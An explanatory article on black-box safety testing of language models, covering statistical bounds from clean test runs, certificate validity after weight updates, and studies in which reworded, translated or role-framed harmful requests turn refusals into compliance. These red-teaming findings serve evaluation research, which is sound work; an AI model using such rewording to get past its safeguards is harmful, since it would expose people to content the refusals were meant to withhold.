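# Black-box testing of AI models and the validity of its results after weight updates

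## What output tests observe and what a certificate claims

Black-box testing of an AI model means sending it inputs and judging the outputs, without examining how the model produced them. The name comes from software testing, where the "box" is a program whose code the tester cannot read. Much of the public evidence about the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, comes from black-box tests. Testers collect prompts, send them to the model, grade the replies (often with the help of another model) and count the bad ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside auditors of the leading models had also mostly worked this way, as far as the public knew in early 2024.

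Regulators and customers who read such counts want to know whether the model will behave well on inputs that nobody tried, and whether it will still do so after the developer has changed it. How well a count of bad replies can predict this depends on what a model is, what the tester could see of it, and how much the tester claims from the count.

### A model, its weights and its random replies

A language model is a mathematical function from text to text. Its output depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set by training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) write this function as f_θ: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs and θ is the weights. Changing θ generally produces a different function.

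That notation simplifies by assigning one output to each input. In service, a model usually computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the surrounding software picks among the candidates at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by assigning each prompt x an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a randomly sampled reply to x shows some behaviour the tester cares about. The paper reports many prompts for which p(x) is below 1% but not zero, including some that the model nearly always refuses but occasionally answers with usable instructions. A single acceptable reply is therefore weak evidence even of how the model will respond to the same prompt again.

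Testers differ in how much of this system they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply) and run further training. Casper and colleagues place various forms of grey-box access between these two, such as access to the probabilities from which the software samples. They add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the model was made and is used, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats it as the minimum that every auditor should have, which is compatible with their view.

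### What changes after release

An update is any change to the weights. The smallest one in ordinary training is a gradient step. The developer takes a batch of examples V, measures the model's error L on it, works out in which direction each weight would have to move for the error to fall, and moves all of them slightly that way:

θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Training a model from scratch takes a very large number of these steps. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a smaller, chosen dataset such as a company's customer-service transcripts. Bakman and colleagues note that deployed models rarely stay the same, because customers fine-tune them for particular tasks, developers update them periodically, and some systems adjust their weights while working on a user's problem.

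Other changes involve no training. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory, and it counts as an update because it alters the weights. A new system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message) leaves the weights alone but changes the function's input. The serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines and samples its replies, can also change.

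Changes to serving software matter for safety claims because they can affect the replies users receive. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the replies of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. A new version of the serving software lowered the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's replies for 56.5 hours, until the company rolled it back. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had previously stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A customer who checked the version number during those hours would not have detected the problem. A careful test record therefore has to identify the weights, the system prompt and the serving set-up, not just the model's name.

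### Testing, evaluation and certification

AI developers use terms such as "testing" and "certification" loosely, and the official definitions are not yet settled. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI, in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The terms are firmer in the older field of checking manufactured goods against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for that field's vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Testing in this sense does not include judging whether the characteristics are good enough. An attestation is a statement that the object has been shown to meet specified requirements. It is called a declaration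 when the maker issues it and a certification when an independent third party does.

In AI, "evaluation" usually refers to a test plus some judgement of what the score means. That judgement is the step between a score and a certificate, but it gets less attention than one might expect. In July 2026, the international measurement network NAAIMES published a best-practice document on automated evaluations that excludes the interpretation of results from its scope (NAAIMES, 2026). It also excludes "red-team" testing, in which people look for inputs that make a system fail.

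A certificate is a statement by a tester or an authority that a named model meets a stated standard, on stated evidence. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, every attestation has a scope, which is the range of objects it covers, and a certified object needs surveillance, or repeated assessment, for the statement to stay valid. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement. Scope and surveillance both apply rather well to AI models. The ISO/IEC standard also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim is true and suits claims about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A tester who vouches for a model's future is making the second kind of claim and should word it as plausible rather than true.

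### Two models and four claims

Suppose a vendor offers a general-purpose chatbot, model A, and an auditor gets black-box access to it. The auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large log of real user messages, sends each one once, and checks every reply against a written standard. None fails, so the auditor issues a certificate. Some months later, the vendor fine-tunes A on a new dataset and replaces it with the result, model B, under the same product name.

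What the auditor is still entitled to say depends on which of these claims the certificate made:

1. The tested replies were acceptable.
2. The failure rate on a stated distribution is below a bound.
3. No input causes failure.
4. The result holds for later versions.

Claim 1 is a report of what happened. Its evidence is the 3,000 replies and a competent judge, and it can be false only if the judge made a mistake. Any test without failures supports it, even if the vendor picked the prompts by hand. It does not even cover the same prompts sent again, since the replies are random.

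For claim 2, the auditor needs to draw prompts at random. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution D produces an unacceptable output, or the average of p(x) over D. If the 3,000 prompts are independent draws from D, the clean result gives an upper bound of about one failure in a thousand, at 95% confidence. The auditor can't calculate such a bound from prompts that somebody chose because they looked relevant, however many there are.

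NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test set, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have larger margins of error because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the set. On one set of science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish a single figure without saying which of the two they mean, and safety scores can be ambiguous in the same way.

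Claim 2 also depends on D being the right distribution. The test distribution is the mix of inputs from which the auditor draws, and the use distribution is the mix that the model receives in service. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can narrow the gap between them by drawing prompts from a trial release, but that this does not help when usage shifts over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found such a shift, with messages unrelated to work growing from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. An auditor who had drawn prompts from the earlier mix would have a sound estimate for that mix, but not necessarily for the later one.

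Claim 3 rules out every unwanted output instead of stating an average. Bakman and colleagues define this exactly. Let O be the set of unwanted input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a working recipe. The model is aligned, in their static sense, if f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O. An auditor could check this by sending every input if the list of inputs were short and the model always gave the same reply to the same input. Neither condition holds for a chatbot. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word prompts, most of them gibberish, and Casper and colleagues observe that the number of possible inputs forces black-box testers to rely on heuristics to choose which ones to send. When replies are random, the claim becomes p(x) = 0 for every x, and no finite number of acceptable replies can establish that a probability is exactly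 zero. The auditor would need a proof about the function itself, and neither 3,000 samples of its output nor three million would contribute to one.

Claim 4 concerns functions that did not exist when the auditor ran the test. Bakman and colleagues formalise a deliberately modest version, which requires the model to still avoid every pair in O after one gradient step on a given dataset V, with any step size α. A model that fails after one step is unlikely to pass after the many steps of a real fine-tuning run. Their definition includes claim 3, because with α = 0 the weights do not change and the updated model is A. An auditor could also base claim 4 on the weaker claim 2 and say only that B's failure rate, too, will be below the bound.

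Testing B afresh would provide evidence for either version, but it yields claim 2 about B and makes the old certificate redundant. To carry the result over from A, the auditor needs an argument that this sort of update cannot push the failure rate past the bound, and that argument has to draw on something besides A's replies. Bakman and colleagues prove that even unlimited black-box querying of a model cannot certify how it will behave after an update.

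### Sample-level assurance

The auditor of model A has sample-level assurance, which is evidence about the tested prompts and, if they were drawn at random, about the average failure rate on the distribution they came from. This evidence supports claims 1 and 2 for the weights and set-up that produced the replies. An accurate certificate would state that model A, identified by its weights, system prompt and serving software, gave no unacceptable replies to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a named log, and that its failure rate on messages of that kind is therefore very probably below one in a thousand. The certificate would not cover model B. B may be as safe as A, or safer, but the auditor has no evidence about that.

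The definition uses an average, which can be the same for very different patterns of failure. A failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time, so that anyone who finds it can get the bad output at will. NIST's statisticians found a mild version of this in ordinary ability tests. A group of models scored about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and the results varied more from question to question. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more. To tell such patterns apart, an auditor has to send the same prompt many times, but the auditor of model A sent each prompt only once.

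### Three thousand prompts against billions

Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT alone handled roughly 29,000 messages per second in mid-2025. A test set of a few thousand prompts equals about a tenth of a second of that traffic. ChatGPT has grown since then, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months.

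If model A's true failure rate is one in a million, the auditor has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 prompts. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same model would produce about 2,500 failures daily. If the true rate equals the auditor's bound of one in a thousand, it would produce 2.5 million.

Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure among n messages as

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

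which creeps towards certainty as n grows, even if every single p(x) is tiny. With a uniform rate of one in a million it is 63% after a million messages and above 99.99% after ten million. That holds even if the test prompts perfectly match what users send.

Whether such numbers are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A vendor can tolerate 2,500 clumsy or impolite replies a day. But even one reply containing working instructions for a chemical weapon may be too many, in which case a certificate would need a far stricter bound than one in a thousand.

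## What a clean test result says about the failure rate

The bound of one in a thousand that the auditor gave for model A comes from a short calculation. Let p be the model's failure rate on the distribution D. A random prompt from D gets an acceptable reply with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, all n replies are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The auditor looks for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

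p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 3,000 prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.0998%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound for a clean test of n prompts is close to 3/n whenever n is more than about 30, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Thus 300 clean replies give a bound of about 1%, 3,000 give about 0.1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many prompts.

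The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and model A may never fail on D. But the test does not rule out a rate that would produce about 1,000 bad replies a day at a million queries a day. The 95% means that an auditor who calculates such bounds for many models will, in the long run, set them too low for at most one in twenty. It is not the probability that model A's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

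### When some replies fail

Suppose instead that three of the 3,000 replies were bad. The observed rate is 0.1%, but the bound has to be higher, since a worse model could have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one for counts like this, finds the p at which three failures or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

Σ (from j = 0 to 3) C(3000, j) pʲ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(3000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j prompts fail. The solution is about 0.26%, or 2,600 bad replies in a day of a million queries. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and the method gives the earlier bound.

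*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to test control software that vendors supply without revealing how it works, such as programs that steer robots or adjust radio networks. It uses them instead of the usual normal (bell-curve) approximation, which becomes unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. Clopper–Pearson bounds hold at any sample size if the trials are independent and all have the same chance of failure.

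If the vendor fine-tunes the model until it handles the three bad prompts correctly and then reruns the same 3,000, a clean result would not bring the bound on the failure rate back down to 0.1%. The vendor has fitted the new model to prompts from that set, so the set is no longer a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. The auditor would have to draw a new sample.

### One failure in a billion

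To bound the failure rate at one in a billion, the auditor needs about three billion clean replies. Sending that many prompts is possible, since ChatGPT received roughly that many a day in mid-2025. Judging the replies is harder, because a person who spent one second on each would need 95 years.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because civil aviation commonly requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

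In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a black-box test of such software would take. They treated a program much as the auditor treats model A. Each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and the tester sees only whether the output is right. Suppose the program may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. That is about 1.1 million years for one test copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. If the program handles ten inputs a second, p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

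Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment, fitted a curve to the fall in its failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and extended the curve to the required level. The last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults tend to show up before rare ones, so each further gain in reliability needs a longer test. They cite data on some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. In their view, testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failure. Fine-tuning a model to remove a bad behaviour raises the same difficulty, and it changes many weights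 at once.

Multiplying the failure rates of a model and a separate filter gives the failure rate of the pair only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the model gives one bad reply in a thousand and the filter misses one bad reply in a thousand, the pair should fail once in a million. Butler and Finelli discuss the same idea in aviation, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A request in an obscure language, for example, could well cause both a chatbot and its filter to fail.

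Could the auditor bring in other knowledge? Littlewood and Strigini work this out with Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For a tester who starts out knowing nothing, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. If we count queries instead of hours, model A has an even chance of getting through its next 3,000 without a failure, and about a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million. A tester can reach a much more favourable conclusion only by starting from a much more favourable belief, and the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief.

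A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful releases, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the releases are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how alike they are.

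Testing can still produce useful numbers at modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends testing with random inputs for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. For a chatbot, a bound of one failure in 100,000 replies requires 300,000 clean replies, which is feasible if software judges them. For a bound of one in a billion, the auditor would need some other kind of evidence.

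### What the calculation takes for granted

Everything so far depends on how the auditor chose the prompts. The formula starts from the chance that a random prompt fails, and a fixed set of hand-written prompts has no such chance attached to it. An expert may have made the set much harder than ordinary use, or may have left out the one subject on which the model fails. The auditor can't tell which. Drawing 3,000 prompts at random from a fixed list of 50,000 does give a valid bound, but for the list. Littlewood and Strigini make the same demand of software tests, whose cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation. They add that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. (The section "Inputs that the test did not sample" takes up the case where test and use differ.)

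A test can easily contain fewer independent trials than prompts. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and has a program reword each one 30 ways, giving 3,000 prompts. If the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the tester has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. But *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that minor changes of wording or format make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases. Rewordings therefore add some information, though less than new requests would.

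If many users ask nearly the same thing, a random sample of their messages will contain many near-copies, but the bound still holds because each message was drawn independently. It fails when the tester draws messages in groups, for instance by picking 100 conversations and counting every message in them as a separate trial. GS and colleagues guard against a similar mistake by restarting their simulator from a new random state before every trial.

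The auditor of model A sampled one reply per prompt. This is the right choice for estimating the average failure rate, because 3,000 replies to different prompts cover more of D than 30 replies each to 100 prompts. But a prompt that fails 1% of the time will usually pass, even though a user who asks for 100 replies to it has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply. The failure rate also depends on the sampling settings, so if the auditor makes the model always pick its most probable next word while the vendor's service picks at random, the test measures the failure rate of a different system.

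If the judge catches only a fraction s of the bad replies, a clean result bounds p × s, and the auditor has to divide that bound by s to get a bound on p. A judge that catches 80% of bad replies raises a bound of 0.1% to only 0.125%. Misses that are all of one kind are a much more serious problem. A judge that can't read a certain programming language may pass every piece of harmful code written in it, and then the test gives no bound for such code.

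False alarms make the model look worse than it is. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies will flag about 30 out of 3,000 even if the model never fails, and counting those flags as failures gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the failure rate. People can recheck 30 replies in an afternoon. Checking the other 2,970 for missed failures takes much longer, so testers are more likely to skip it, even though missed failures make the model look safer than it is.

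### A proposal to certify the failure rate

Regulators might still want risk expressed as a number. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, observe that the European Union's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework call for developers to assess risk before release, but neither defines acceptable risk numerically or provides a way to measure it. They propose two-stage certification modelled on aviation.

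In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation within which the system has to keep working, such as differences of phrasing or noise in a camera image. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which also reflects a decision to tolerate some accidents. They insist that engineers can't derive δ, because it is a value judgement that the public should be able to see and contest. In the second stage, the developer estimates an upper bound on the failure rate with two existing statistical tools, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The certificate does not carry over after a material update, so the developer has to sample the new version and test it against the same δ and ε.

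The first of the tools is RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories and give each category a confidence score. RoMA estimates how likely a random disturbance of one particular input is to produce a confident mistake. It works as follows:

1. Take one input, such as a photograph of a truck, and make many randomly disturbed copies, none of which differs from the original by more than ε.
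2. Run the model on every copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong category.
3. Check with a standard test (Anderson–Darling) whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If not, rescale them with a formula called the Box–Cox transformation and check again. If they still don't fit, stop and report failure.
4. Calculate from the mean and spread of the scores how much of the fitted curve lies above a chosen confidence threshold. That share is the estimated probability of a confident mistake.

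In one of Levy and Katz's examples, 10,000 disturbed copies of an image gave wrong-category scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of disturbances should cause a confident mistake.

Mistakes are often so rare that a few hundred copies would produce none, and the rule of three would then give a weak bound. To improve on counting, RoMA also uses how close each correct answer came to being wrong, and extrapolates from that to mistakes that did not appear in the test. The result therefore depends on the normal curve being the right shape.

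The scores often aren't normally distributed. When Levy and Katz tried RoMA on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, the raw scores passed the normality check for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. With rescaling, RoMA completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another. A pass is still limited evidence, because it covers only the scores in the sample. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to the part of a normal curve beyond six standard deviations, and a sample of 1,000 seldom reaches four. Two distributions can look the same in such a sample while their probabilities further out differ by orders of magnitude.

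RoMA deals with one input at a time. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended it to a whole category in *gRoMA*, which samples inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then calculates a margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. They tested an image classifier on 100 images per category and got robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is too wide to support a claim of one failure in a hundred, let alone one in a billion.

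The margin is also less secure than it appears. Hoeffding's inequality requires known limits on the values being averaged, and Levy and colleagues set these at five standard deviations either side of the mean, which again relies on a normal distribution. If we know only that each score lies between 0 and 1, then with 100 images the inequality guarantees only that the chance of the average being more than five points (0.05) too high is at most 61%.

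### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They take δ from aviation, at one failure in a billion operating hours, and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each gets a weight ω for how often the car encounters it, and the weighted failure probabilities must not add up to more than δ:

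Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

The developer would then collect images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, simulate the three disturbances, and apply RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept and leave to future work tests on a real system, including issuing new certificates after successive updates. They report no measured failure rate, so the example shows what a certificate would look like but not whether any braking system could qualify for one.

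Testing with RoMA probably can't show that a model's failure rate is below one in a billion, because it would take too many images. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples that bound needs at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. If each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it is about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own RoMA run. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion trials, with no failures among them. The units also don't match, because δ is a rate per hour, while RoMA gives a probability per disturbed image, and the formula has no term for the number of images the camera takes in an hour. When Butler and Finelli converted between such units for flight software, the permitted failure rate fell by several orders of magnitude.

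gRoMA also leaves out images that the model misclassifies before any disturbance is added. The classifier in the gRoMA experiment got 6.3% of its test images wrong in this way, and those errors do not affect its robustness scores. A braking system could likewise miss some pedestrians in clear images and still get a good score.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, and that it no longer holds if conditions move outside ε. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the system fails badly, in which case the procedure would certify an unsafe system. They expect difficulties with language models because changes to text are discrete, unlike noise in an image.

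Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, had already tried RoMA on text. They used two small language models that label sentences as positive or negative in tone, and replaced words with others of similar meaning. The scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores failed the check for normality even after rescaling. RoMA's robustness estimates were still close to the exact figures from trying every possible typing error (94.44% against 94.61% for one model, and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other).

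RoMA also agreed to within one percentage point with an exact method on networks small enough for that method to handle. This is good evidence for RoMA at the failure rates tested, which were about 11% to 95%. An error of one point hardly matters at those rates, but it would make a claimed failure rate of one in a million meaningless.

The larger obstacle for chatbots is that a free-text reply has no runner-up category whose score RoMA could use. RoMA also needs the model's confidence scores, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box access. The first stage of the proposal still seems sound to me as policy, because a certificate should state its threshold and range of inputs in advance. An authority could adopt that stage and have developers use the binomial bound in the second.

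### Forecasting failures that the test did not see

Jones and colleagues also measure how close a model comes to failing, but for free-text replies, using each prompt's elicitation probability p(x). In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values, so the researchers try to predict how high those values will go as the number of prompts grows.

They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), which spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. If it applies, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ increases. They fit the line to the ten highest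 scores in the test and extend it. The score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds then satisfies

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size, and if the straight line holds, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who had tried 1,000 prompts and found no p(x) above 10⁻⁴ would have reason to expect that 100,000 prompts would include one that works about once in 60 tries.

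Jones and colleagues tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the information. For four models, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the highest p(x) in the larger set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% in the setting that the paper highlights, with 900 prompts in the test and 90,000 in the simulated deployment.

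Across all settings, the Gumbel method's worst-prompt forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was off by an average of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The difference in how often they underestimate may matter more for a safety test, because an underestimate gives the developer false confidence.

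Most of these forecasts predict a proxy for harm. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the answer, or one key word in it, because they could calculate this from the model's output probabilities. A tester without those probabilities has to sample many replies to each prompt. The researchers also tested this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 prompts with at least 100 replies to each, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecasts stayed accurate, with an average logarithmic error of 0.17, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. But checking for a key word is a crude way to detect harm, because it would count a warning that names the ingredient as a failure and miss correct instructions that use another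 name for it.

The method therefore extracts more information from a test than the rule of three does, but it needs many more replies per prompt and assumes a particular shape for the tail. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different random test set can change its slope. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and Jones and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the forecasts would extend to billions of queries. Updating model A changes p(x) for every prompt, so model B would need a new forecast.

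The forecasts also require that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. In the experiments, both sets did, because the same model wrote them from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt their prompts to what works, and that users find new uses for models as they learn what the models can do.

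## Inputs that the test did not sample

Suppose model A gives unacceptable replies to messages in Faroese, the language of the Faroe Islands, and nobody has noticed. One message in 10,000 in the vendor's log is in Faroese. A random draw of 3,000 prompts from the log has a 74% chance of including no Faroese messages, so the auditor will probably see a clean result and issue the certificate.

The harm the flaw does then depends on who uses the model. If the mix of messages stays the same as in the log, model A fails once in 10,000 messages. The auditor has missed the flaw, but the certified bound of one failure in 1,000 messages still holds. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues apply to this situation.

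Suppose a bank in the Faroe Islands puts model A on its website, and half of its customers write in Faroese. The failure rate on that website is 50%. The auditor's bound was correct for the log, but the bank's messages are very different from those in the log. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

Even if customers keep sending the same kinds of prompts, an attacker can do damage by trying unusual ones, such as prompts in Faroese, until one works. The auditor's bound doesn't cover this, because the attacker isn't drawing prompts at random.

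### Rewording a request

An auditor might think to test rare languages, but many flaws don't fall into such a recognizable category. For example, a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with another that most people would consider the same request.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a controlled experiment to measure how the form of a harmful request affects models' replies. They took 370 harmful requests from public test sets and made four more versions of each: a paraphrase produced by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all five versions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used Claude to grade the replies. Claude's verdicts agreed closely with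 a human grader's on a sample.

The overall share of unsafe replies changed little between versions of the requests, and most of the statistically significant changes were decreases. But the requests that got unsafe replies differed from version to version. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their original wording and an unsafe reply in at least one other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five versions.

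To test whether chance could explain this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of each request five times to two of the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from word choice. The verdict did not change for any of the 370 requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports less stable behaviour, with an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, so chance may play a larger part with other models and prompts.

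Three of the four new versions also came from the same Chinese translation software, which makes them a narrow sample of what users might type. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts, the models refused 6% to 18% that they had answered in the original wording. Because the instability occurred in both directions, it looks more like a general sensitivity to wording than a special weakness in safety training.

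None of this invalidates a bound computed from prompts drawn at random from a log, because the draw samples the wording along with everything else. But a tester who tries only one wording of a request and sees a refusal cannot conclude that the model refuses the request in other wordings.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested 25 variants of each of 65 or 66 requests for malicious material that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. Some variants gave the model a role, such as researcher, and others added conditions or changed the level of detail. Both models refused about 95% of the variants, but at least one variant got at least partial compliance for 28% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1.

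The failures were clustered in certain requests. Variants of requests for ransomware notes succeeded 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while variants of requests for malware code never succeeded. If the failures had been spread evenly, GPT-4o's failure rate of 4.4% per variant would have produced at least one failure in about two thirds of the requests. The sample is small, and some of Heverin's variants are not pure rewordings because they change what the model is supposed to deliver.

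A verdict of "refused" or "complied" also hides how close the model came to the other one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt, even when it was tiny. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, collected k replies from it, and corrected for the fact that the original model would seldom have written them:

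p(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Here h(yᵢ) is 1 if reply yᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, P is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and Q is the probability that the unsafe model would. The method needs a tenth to a twentieth as many replies as direct sampling, but it requires access to the weights.

Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. Rewording a question often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The 10,000 direct samples per question are too few to confirm an estimate as low as the first. The high estimates are easier to check, and direct sampling of the riskiest rewordings did produce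 harmful replies sooner.

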